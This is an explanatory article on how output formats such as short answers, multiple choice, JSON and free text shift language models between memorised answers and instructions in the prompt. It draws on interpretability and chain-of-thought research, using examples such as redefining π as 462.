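# How output format shifts language models between memorised answers and prompt instructions

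## Memorised answers, prompt instructions and output formats

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and people use it by typing a prompt, which can include a question, background material and instructions. The model's response draws on both the associations it learned in training and the prompt. These usually lead to the same answer, but sometimes they conflict, for example when the prompt reports a fact newer than the training text or gives a familiar word a new meaning. The model can then base its answer on either.

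Prompts also tend to fix the form of the reply. A multiple-choice test allows a letter from A to D. Software that passes the reply to another program may need JSON, a notation of named fields and values that programs can read. Someone chatting with the model will take ordinary prose. The form may change the answer itself, because a model composes its reply in small steps and the form affects which steps come before the answer. Researchers therefore study how the form changes accuracy and, more narrowly, whether some forms make a model fall back on memorised answers that conflict with the prompt.

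### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. For each new token, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) sets out, a neural network takes in the prompt and everything generated so far, and gives a score (a logit) to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

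Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the distribution sharper, and raising it makes the distribution flatter. Software called the decoder picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, "4" with a score of 2 and "3" with a score of 1 (the numbers are invented). Random sampling at temperature 1 gives "4" 73% of the time and "3" 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives "4" every time. Decoder settings alone can therefore change how often an answer appears, so a fair comparison of two formats has to keep them fixed.

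The loop never goes back to change a token. The model can write a correction later, if the format leaves room for one, but the original token stays in the text and influences everything after it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which 3% of the probability at each step sits on implausible tokens. Pure sampling over 500 tokens will then almost certainly draw at least one of them, and the rest of the reply builds on it.

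### Two sources behind one set of probabilities

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of information behind the scores. The first is the network's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts until they carry information from the training text. The second is the prompt, which the network processes only when someone uses the model. Both sources affect the answer through the same scores.

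A model's pretrained prior, or memorised answer, is the answer it favours because of training, before the prompt's particular instructions have any effect. For example, a trained model is likely to continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). An in-context instruction is a rule, fact or redefinition that the prompt tells the model to apply. A context-memory conflict occurs when the instruction supports a different answer from the memorised one.

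Such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final, so a model that learned the old fact needs the prompt to supply the new one. Giving the memorised answer is a fault only when the prompt has the authority to override it. A user would want the model to use the updated fact about Argentina, but to keep its memorised answer if a stranger had slipped a false statement into a document it was reading.

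In the example that runs through the sections below, the prompt clearly has that authority. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which McKenzie and colleagues describe. Xudong Shen's winning entry, Redefine, consists of 1,244 questions that give a common symbol or word a new meaning and then set a simple task with it. One of them tells the model to "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π. The instructed answer is 4. The memorised answer is 3, since π is ordinarily 3.14159. What makes the question handy is that it needs almost no calculation, and no plausible slip of arithmetic leads from 462 to 3. (How models fare on the task is a matter for the section on short answers.)

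### The same question in five formats

There are many ways to ask a model the question about π. The question in the table comes from the contest, but the formatting requests and replies are made up for illustration.

| Format | Request added to the question | Reply with the instructed answer | Reply with the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Give the digit only. | 4 | 3 |
| Two-option choice | A. 3, B. 4. Give the letter only. | B | A |
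| JSON, answer first | Reply in JSON with the fields "answer" and "reasoning", in that order. | `{"answer": 4, "reasoning": "π is now 462."}` | `{"answer": 3, "reasoning": "π is 3.14159."}` |
| JSON, reasoning first | Reply in JSON with the fields "reasoning" and "answer", in that order. | `{"reasoning": "π is now 462.", "answer": 4}` | `{"reasoning": "π is 3.14159.", "answer": 3}` |
| Free text | None | You have set π to 462, so its first digit is 4. | The first digit of π is 3. |

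In a short-answer format, the model gives only the answer, with no visible reasoning before it, so the digit is the first thing it writes. The network has to compute the choice between 4 and 3 in one step. The two-option version is a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed options. This adds the small task of matching the digit to its letter, and it also places the memorised answer in the prompt right before the model replies.

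JSON is the most common form of structured output, which is an answer laid out in machine-readable form. If the answer field comes first, the format adds only a bracket, a field name and some punctuation before the digit, and the reasoning comes too late to affect it. If the reasoning field comes first, the model can write 462 before it produces a digit, and that text affects the digit's probabilities. The model can also write 3.14159, which would shift the probabilities the other way. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought.

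In a free-form response, the model writes ordinary text with no imposed length, options or structure, so it may state the digit at once or first write text leading up to it.

### Four things that "format" covers

"Format" can refer to what the prompt requests, what the decoder enforces, how much text may come before the answer, or how someone scores the output. An experimenter can change any one of these while leaving the others mostly unchanged, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

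A format request is wording in the prompt that asks for an answer in a particular form. It doesn't force the model to comply, so a model told to give only the digit may still write a sentence. But because the request is part of the prompt, it can shift the probabilities of every token that follows, including the digit.

In constrained decoding, the decoder enforces the output format by blocking every next token that would break it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an object with one field, named "value". An opening bracket is allowed at the start, but once the model has written the bracket and the first letters of the field name, a second opening bracket would make the JSON invalid, so the decoder sets its probability to zero. How much the decoder enforces depends on the product. OpenAI's documentation page *Structured Outputs* contrasts a JSON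 mode, which produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular layout, with a stricter feature that makes the reply follow a schema, a description of the permitted fields and the type of value in each.

An answer can fit the required format and still be wrong. A schema that calls for a number accepts both 3 and 4, and OpenAI warns that values inside valid JSON can be incorrect. A schema can also list the permitted values, and one that listed only 3 and 4 would amount to a forced choice. Requests for a format and constraints that enforce it are usually used together, so separating their effects takes some care. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) examine the effect of the request before any constraint applies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports accuracy for free text, requested JSON and enforced JSON, then subtracts these figures to isolate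 each effect.

Output formats also differ in how much text the model can write before its answer, even when both formats are JSON. According to OpenAI's documentation, fields come out in the order in which the schema lists them, so swapping two lines of a schema can decide whether the model reasons before or after it answers. Some models also do extended thinking, which is chain of thought in a separate scratchpad before the visible reply, so a one-digit reply may follow pages of reasoning. A study of short answers therefore has to report whether the scratchpad was on, or readers cannot tell what the model lost by answering briefly.

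The readout is the rule that turns model output into a scored answer. One broad kind searches the text the model generates, and the other compares the probabilities of a few candidate answers without having the model generate any text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the standard form of the second kind, in which the model's answer to a prompt x is whichever of the candidates a(1) to a(k) has the highest log P(a|x).

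The original Redefine question works in the second way. Its prompt stops where the answer should begin and lists no options. The scorer then compares the probabilities of "4" and "3", rescaled so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "4" a probability of 2% and "3" a probability of 1%, the rescaled scores are 67% and 33%. These look like a considered preference between two digits, even if nearly all the remaining probability was on words such as "The" because the model was about to write a sentence. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) calls this scoring "effectively a variant of constrained decoding", because it limits the model to the candidates and prevents any reasoning before the answer.

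Borchmann also separates tests that show the model all the options from tests that score each option without showing the others. The difference is clear in a question like "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", where "puppy" is correct if the other options are "chicken" and "lizard" but wrong if one of them is "horse". The difference is subtler for π, where showing the options puts a 3 in the prompt.

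Searching the reply's text for an answer can also produce scoring errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a rule that takes the first character of the reply as the chosen letter if it is a valid option, and otherwise searches the lines from last to first for a letter standing alone. Read literally, that rule would score a reply that opens "Because π is now 462" as a B. Fouilhé and colleagues let the model write up to ten tokens and search them for either answer. They then check the result against a comparison of probabilities, which still works when a long preamble would use up the ten tokens.

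### Lower accuracy and a return to memory

The anchoring rate is the share of conflict questions on which the model gives the memorised answer although the prompt has overridden it. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to questions about redefined physical constants and units. They also ask each question without the redefinition to find out what the model normally answers. When the redefinition is included, they count a reply as correct if it adopts the new value, and as anchored if it gives the answer that was right before the redefinition and is now wrong. They class all other replies as completely wrong, including blanks, inconsistent replies and refusals to redefine anything.

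So if N conflict questions produce C correct replies, M memorised ones and O others, then

C + M + O = N, accuracy = C / N, anchoring rate = M / N.

A fall in C must raise M or O, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. In another invented example, a model answers 100 conflict questions in free text. It gets 80 right, gives the memorised answer to 10 and does something else on 10. In a short-answer format it gets only 60 right. If the memorised answers have risen to 30, the format has shifted the model towards its prior. If they are still at 10 and the other errors have risen to 30, the format has lowered accuracy in some other way.

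The other errors include arithmetic slips, unreadable output and guesses. If a prompt sets π to 462 and asks for π times 3, a model might use the new value but miscalculate, writing 1,286 instead of 1,386. The memorised answer would be about 9.42. A JSON reply that hits the length limit before its closing bracket may fail to parse, and the scorer then marks it wrong even if the answer in it was correct. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) sort errors in logic problems in a similar way. They separate "semantic override", their term for a return to the pretrained meaning, from dropped constraints, misread tasks and unstated assumptions. One of their problems asks about the equation F = (not F) or A, which holds only if A and F are both 1. A reply that F is always 1 drops the condition on A, but this isn't semantic override because the prompt hasn't redefined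 anything.

A choice between two options hides these distinctions. When the options are 3 and 4, O is zero, and every failure to follow the prompt counts as a memorised answer. A model that guessed at random would have an anchoring rate of 50%, even though its answers did not depend on the memorised value 3.14159. Adding options that match neither the prompt nor memory helps. So does asking the question without the redefinition, because a model that guessed between two options would be right only half the time there too. Fouilhé and colleagues run a similar check to avoid misreading low anchoring rates. A model that never learned a fact cannot return to it, so a low rate may reflect ignorance rather than obedience to the prompt.

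The baseline has to use the same format as the conflict question, where the prompt contradicts a memorised answer. If short answers lower a model's score by 20 points even when the prompt redefines nothing, a similar drop on redefined questions is not evidence that the model has shifted towards its memorised answers. Few studies vary both the format and the conflict. Experiments that vary the format on ordinary questions can only measure accuracy, because the memorised answers to those questions are mostly correct.

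Even a careful count of anchored answers doesn't establish why the anchoring rate changes with the output format. The hardest question about π in Stringli and colleagues asks for the surface area of the Earth. The usual figure, about 510 million square kilometres, is in many reference books, and a model may be able to recall it whole. If the prompt sets π to 462, the answer is about 75 billion, which the model has to work out from the radius. A format that leaves no room for working prevents this calculation, but the model can still give the recalled figure. The anchoring rate could therefore rise without any change in how strongly the model favours its memory over the prompt.

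## How a model chooses between memory and the prompt

The question about π gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. Most research on how models weigh memory against the prompt uses something simpler, a false statement followed by a question about the same fact:

*The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:*

If a prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, the memorised answer is "Warsaw" and the answer the prompt supports is "London". In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 prompts of this kind by pairing each country with the capitals of others, and tested them on small Pythia and GPT-2 models. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. They added the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and five more kinds of fact, such as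 who wrote a book or which sport an athlete plays.

These prompts leave unclear whether the model should accept the false statement. Someone who types one might want "London", perhaps as part of a game, or might be mistaken. The share of memorised answers still shows whether memory or the prompt had more influence, but it is not quite an anchoring rate, which applies only where the prompt should override memory.

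### The log-probability gap

After "A:", the two probabilities of interest are P(London | prompt) and P(Warsaw | prompt). The difference between their logarithms is the log-probability gap:

gap = log P(London | prompt) − log P(Warsaw | prompt)

The gap is positive when the model favours the prompt and negative when it favours memory. If London, the prompt's answer, has a probability of 30% and Warsaw, the memorised answer, has 60% (invented numbers), the gap is log(0.30 / 0.60), or about −0.69.

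At temperature 1, the gap equals the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax, z(London) − z(Warsaw). This is because softmax divides the exponential of each score by the same sum, which cancels out in the ratio. Many parts of the network add to these scores, so researchers can work out how much a particular part contributes to the gap.

Fouilhé and colleagues measured the models' answers in two ways, from generated text and from probabilities. The two measures correlated closely on how often a model gave the memorised answer (0.98), but less closely on how often it gave the prompt's answer (0.73), mainly because the models sometimes wrote a third answer.

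### Reading the gap layer by layer

The network is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token at a time and supply much of the model's memorised information.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises earlier research on how models ordinarily recall facts. MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about Poland to the numbers that represent the token "Poland". Attention heads then carry the relevant fact to the last token of the prompt, where the model computes what comes next. If the prompt contains a false statement, attention heads can also copy "London" from it, and that answer competes with the recalled one.

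The logit lens is a technique that shows at which layer one answer becomes more likely than the other. Fouilhé and colleagues took the numbers at the last token after each layer and put them straight through the network's final step, skipping the remaining layers. They then calculated the log-probability gap between the two answers at every layer and averaged it over 500 prompts. In all the model families, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

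In at least one model, the choice between memory and the prompt came well before the chosen answer became readable. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, to follow or ignore a false statement in the prompt, as instructed. They then copied the outputs of some attention layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. When they switched the model towards the prompt's answer, the probability of that answer stayed low until after layer 24.

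A false statement can also weaken recall. Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens that name a person, building or artwork from taking in information from the false statement, and the models shifted strongly towards memorised answers. Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers restored the MLPs' original outputs, so the statement had been reducing the MLPs' contribution. The effect seems to depend on timing. When a photograph replaced the name, the models needed more layers to identify its subject, and by then recall was already under way. Google's Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference between the two.

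### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the scores of the memorised city and the city in the prompt. They called heads that consistently favoured the memorised city memory heads, and those that consistently favoured the city in the prompt in-context heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranks heads by a different measure of importance and labels the top 5% for each source as memory heads or context heads. According to the paper, the conflict arises where the two groups bring inconsistent information to the last token.

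Yu and colleagues tested one memory head by multiplying its output by −0.7, so that it subtracted what it would normally add. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

Changing this one head has a striking effect, but the head seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general. Many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical. When the researchers made the same change on a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid ones.

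The same attention head can push a model towards its memorised answer with one prompt and towards the prompt's answer with another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage supporting the same false claim. In a Gemma model, it identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single sentence. After a coherent passage, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these heads raised it by 13 percentage points after a single sentence but lowered it by 17 after a coherent passage.

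The effects of removing heads were also not additive. With the coherent passage, the memorised answer started at a probability of 3%. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 12% and removing the three most helpful raised it to 24%, but removing the ten most helpful raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues explain both results by saying that what a head does depends on what earlier layers pass to it. The label "memory head" therefore describes how a head behaves on a certain kind of prompt, and may not hold for another.

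### A single direction inside the network

If the choice of source isn't fixed in particular heads, it might still show up in the numbers that the heads write to. Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction in those numbers that controls the choice, and found one at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. If h is the list of numbers at the last token and u is the direction (with length 1), their intervention is

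h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

This replaces h's component along u with a chosen value c. The researchers set c to 6 to make the model follow the prompt and to −6 to make it follow memory, and left out the written instruction about which source to use. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. The specially trained model got 83% right this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction instead. The ordinary chat version got 73%. The researchers found similar directions in a Gemma model and a Mistral model.

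The method worked better when the model could copy its answer from the prompt. One arithmetic task states that 5 = 9 and then asks for (5 + 1) / 2, so the memorised answer is 3 and the answer that follows from the prompt is 5. The models did worse on this kind of question than on one where the prompt stated the final result. The π question is in between, since the prompt states 462 but the model still has to pick out the 4.

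Steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction without intervention. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with claims that differed only in how authoritative they sounded. One prompt contained the claim that the grass is definitely purple, and another presented this as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14%. The researchers then measured how far each run lay along an "authority" direction and swapped the values between matching prompts.

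They report that the swaps closed 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, an open model. But these figures add the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, a single swap closed about a third of the difference in Qwen. The direction therefore explains part of the effect, but much of it must come through other mechanisms.

The direction also transferred poorly between subjects. When Shih and colleagues derived it from questions about colours, it scored only 9% on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% when they derived it from the materials questions themselves. Minder and colleagues' direction transferred better to new datasets, and they suggest that it may be fundamental to how models choose. The two studies may have found different directions, since Minder and colleagues fitted theirs to flip the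 answer after an explicit instruction about which source to use, whereas the authority direction comes from differences in how a claim is presented.

### Size, frequency and post-training

Larger models tend to give more memorised answers. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between size and the memorised-answer rate was 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 over all six kinds of fact. This is partly because larger models know more. When the prompt did not conflict with memory, the smallest Pythia model tested recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. For capitals, though, models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more, so memory and the prompt did compete.

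Small models may also follow prompts less closely than they appear to. When the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the city in the prompt 97% of the time, apparently just repeating a city from the prompt. The same change cut the largest Pythia model's preference for that city from 51% to 9%.

A model's choice also depends on how often the names involved appear in its training text. Yu and colleagues counted names in the Pile, the collection of text that Pythia was trained on, and found that models were more likely to give the memorised capital for countries that appear often. Models also gave the city in the prompt more often when its name was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was common, such as Beijing.

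In the larger retest, 17 of the 31 models clearly showed the effect of country frequency. Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised capital 18% of the time for the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 80% for the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may memorise even rare facts well. Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. But Qwen's training data is private, so the researchers had to estimate frequency from a general word list, and the estimate may be inaccurate.

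The effect may also not appear until something activates the memorised answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five commercial and open models a false statement before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it almost every time, whether the subject was obscure or famous. In another test, the model first answered the question from memory and then received the false statement in the next turn. It switched to the false answer on 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of famous ones.

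Post-training, which turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, raises the rate of memorised answers in some models and lowers it in others. In Qwen3, it lowered the rate for capitals by an average of 10 points. In Ministral-3, the rate was 41 points higher in the Instruct versions than in the base models, and 14 points lower in the Reasoning versions than in the base models. These tests used plain text without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's, and the models had only ten tokens to answer. The results may therefore not show how the same models behave in a chat, or how the Reasoning versions behave when they have room to reason.

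### Question wording and filler text

All of these effects are smaller than what a change of wording can do. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and varied the text that followed it. For Qwen3-14B, three of the wordings gave these results:

| Text after the false statement | Share of memorised answers |
|---|---|
| Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | 0% |
| The capital of Poland is | 71% |
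| Of course, the capital of Poland is | 95% |

Depending on the wording, the same model given the same false statement can appear to accept correction completely or resist it almost entirely. Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95% between the first wording and the last. The largest swings in the newer families were all above 65 points, while the old GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16. The researchers don't know which features of the wording cause this. The phrase "Of course" may contribute by suggesting common knowledge, though a bare continuation without it still moved Qwen3-14B by 71 points.

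Text unrelated to the question can also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. The researchers inserted about 128 tokens on the biology of plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. It generally rose in the larger Pythia models too, but fell in the smallest ones. Results in other model families were mixed. The share rose by 23 percentage points in one Ministral-3 Reasoning model, but fell by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

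Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement more often when the biology filler separated it from the question. When the filler came first and the false statement came right before the question, only 41% of answers followed the prompt.

Relevant text had more predictable effects. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage that supported the claim raised the probability of the prompt's answer in all 31 models, though by only one point in some. Stating the false sentence twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% prompt-following.

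### How the task changes which source prevails

Most of the prompts so far don't specify which source the model should use. Jeripity Venkata specified it for 100 questions, and this had the largest effect in the study. When told to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", all five models followed the false document essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

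Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built several tasks from the same facts. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage in one task, answer from the passage alone in another, and answer from its own knowledge despite the passage in a third. Further tasks required both the passage's point of view and the model's own. When the passage conflicted with the model's memory, it made little difference to copying but lowered performance on all the other tasks.

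GPT-5.2 sometimes answered from memory when it should have used the passage, and sometimes did the reverse. When it had to rely on the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage contained an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with its memory. When it had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89% with an agreeing passage, 34% with a plausible contradicting one and 72% with an implausible contradicting one. A general tendency to follow the prompt therefore helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Repeating the passage, for example, improved answers that were supposed to come from it.

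Many studies use a language model to score free text, and Sun and colleagues found that the scorer's own memory can interfere with this task too. In one case, a passage gave absurd advice for toothache, including motor oil, and a model correctly reported what the passage said. GPT-4o marked the answer as wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If a study scores free-form responses this way but checks multiple-choice letters automatically, a difference between the formats could come from the scorer.

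Tests that use invented conflicts are also a limited guide to ordinary use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that models reject what they read more often in synthetic tests than in tests that use real documents. It also found that facts which change often were harder to override than facts which never change. This is a problem because changing facts, such as who holds the football world title, are the ones the prompt most often needs to update.

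### What this implies for output formats

None of these experiments put the same conflict question in several output formats. Fouilhé and colleagues had every model continue plain text, and Paraselli and colleagues asked for one to three words. Sun and colleagues used multiple choice, with a written explanation before the choice, for every task except copying. The task and the format therefore changed together, and the small effect of conflict on copying could be due to either. (Stringli and colleagues did compare formats on redefined constants and units, which the section on multiple choice takes up.)

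Still, the wording results are a good reason to expect format effects. A format often changes the last few words before the answer, and changing those words moved Qwen3-14B from 0% to 95%. In the π example, a reply that begins "The first digit of π is" resembles many sentences in the training text that continue with 3. A JSON field called "first_digit_of_pi" might also make 3 more likely. Or it might resemble computer code, where a name can stand for any value, and make 4 more likely. We can't tell which from the experiments on capitals.

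A format request also makes the prompt longer, and the added length may itself affect the answer. In one experiment, Shih and colleagues added redundant lines to their prompts, including an instruction to output each possible answer unchanged. The difference between authoritative and doubtful claims shrank from 45 points to 12 on questions about countries, and from 49 to about 7 on questions about US states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect, so a few lines of formatting instructions could plausibly do the same.

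The direction of any such effect is hard to predict, since the same filler text raised prompt-following in some models and lowered it in others. Such an effect also makes comparisons between formats easy to get wrong. If an experimenter tests one JSON prompt against one free-text prompt, a 20-point difference in memorised answers could come from the JSON or from incidental wording. Testing several wordings within each format would show how much of the difference is due to the format.

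## Short answers and the loss of intermediate steps

A request such as "Give the digit only" removes any text the model would have written between the question and the answer. This could favour memorised answers for two reasons. The model has fewer steps in which to work out what the instruction implies, and it can't repeat the instruction just before it answers. A large body of theory supports the first reason, though most of it concerns problems much harder than finding the first digit of 462.

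### Averaging over reasoning traces

Let x be the prompt, y an answer, and r a reasoning trace, which is one possible chain of thought. In a short-answer format, the model picks its answer straight from p(y | x). If it reasons first, its chance of ending at y is an average over all the traces it might write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

p(y | x, with reasoning) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

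The sum runs over all possible traces r. Suppose the question is about π, the only possible answers are 3 and 4, and a model that answers at once gives "4" a probability of 60%. The traces fall into three groups (all the numbers are invented):

| What the trace contains | Chance of such a trace | Chance of "4" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats that π is now 462 | 80% | 98% | 78.4% |
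| Recites 3.14159 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mentions neither value | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |

The products add up to about 85%, so reasoning cuts the anchoring rate from 40% to 15%. But the gain depends on which traces the model tends to write. If it recited 3.14159 half the time and repeated the 462 only 40% of the time, the total would be 48%, and reasoning would do harm. (Models do sometimes reason their way back to a memorised answer, as the next section describes.)

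A model that reasons still has to choose between memory and the prompt, but it chooses earlier, when it writes a value for π. There is some reason to expect it to choose well there and then stick to its choice, because repeating the false sentence about a capital helped the Pythia models follow the prompt. The second copy was in the prompt rather than in the model's reply, but the network processes both the same way.

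### What one pass can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing the attention heads and MLPs described earlier. A 32-layer transformer runs through 32 layers to produce each token, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds parallel computation within each layer but no sequential steps. Generating a token does add sequential steps, because the token is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can build on it.

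Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks where each one ends up. The obvious method is to update the positions after every move, so a hundred moves take a hundred sequential steps. A model that can write out its work can record the positions as it goes, while one that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into its layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the writing adds. The table gives their results for an input of length n, with the first row taken from earlier work:

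| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

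TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The cup problem belongs in the third row, since five cups have only 120 possible arrangements. In this theory a short chain of thought adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which log n steps would help.

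In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that the network rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do. A transformer that answers at once is then limited to a smaller class, AC⁰, which lacks the majority gates. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, needed no written steps. On the other three, including a version of the cup problem, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed, while those with written steps succeeded with only a few.

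These theorems only describe what happens as the input grows without bound, so a deep enough network could handle any particular length in one pass. The gap between the first and third rows of the table depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain the harder problems. The positive results show, under somewhat idealised assumptions, that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

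To answer the π question, the model has to find the definition in the prompt and take its first digit. These are the same two steps whatever the value, so this isn't a hard serial problem, and no theorem prevents a transformer from doing it in a single forward pass. If a model told that π is 462 answers 3, something else must explain the answer, such as how strongly the model favours the memorised value. The theorems are more relevant when the redefined value is used in a long calculation.

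### Removing the reasoning from trained models

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to make predictions about trained models. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach, averaged over the task's questions. A transformer that answers immediately can't beat this ceiling, regardless of its training.

Their main test resembles the cup problem. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the model has to name the final one after a series of rotations. For long series, the ceiling without intermediate steps is 1 in 60 (1.7%), the same as guessing. Small four-layer transformers that had learned to write down every intermediate orientation answered correctly at every length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Transformers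 without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

The researchers also described the task in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 62% right after four rotations. With no reasoning, or with filler in its place, none of the models got more than 3%. A lack of depth can't explain these failures, though the pattern looks similar to the earlier effect. An eight-layer transformer can follow 110 rotations after suitable training, and the Qwen3 models are far deeper. They also did just as badly on two related tasks whose ceiling is 100%. They had probably never learned a one-pass method for any of the three tasks.

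The losses on ordinary mathematics were also large. Across four open models, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. These problems do not contradict anything the models have memorised, so the drops do not measure a return to memorised answers.

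How the models used their reasoning is more relevant to conflicts between memorised answers and prompt instructions. On the AIME problems, He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and made it answer. It got 33% right, and the kept text already stated the answer in 38% of cases. Shuffling the sentences of the full reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points in any model, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as deleting the reasoning. The models therefore seem to produce their final answer mostly by finding a sentence that states it and copying from it. If the same is true of redefined terms, a model that has written "π is now 462" would mostly just need to copy that value into its answer.

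Restating the question may be all the reasoning a model needs on the π question. But on long series of rotations, a model that restates the question instead of working through it will do no better than guessing, because the restatement contains none of the intermediate orientations.

### How many steps models manage without writing

Questions that need two or three lookups in a row fall between these extremes. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports tests that used invented facts so that models could not have memorised the combined answers. The researchers trained models including GPT-4o on the facts, then asked questions that required two of them. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was real.

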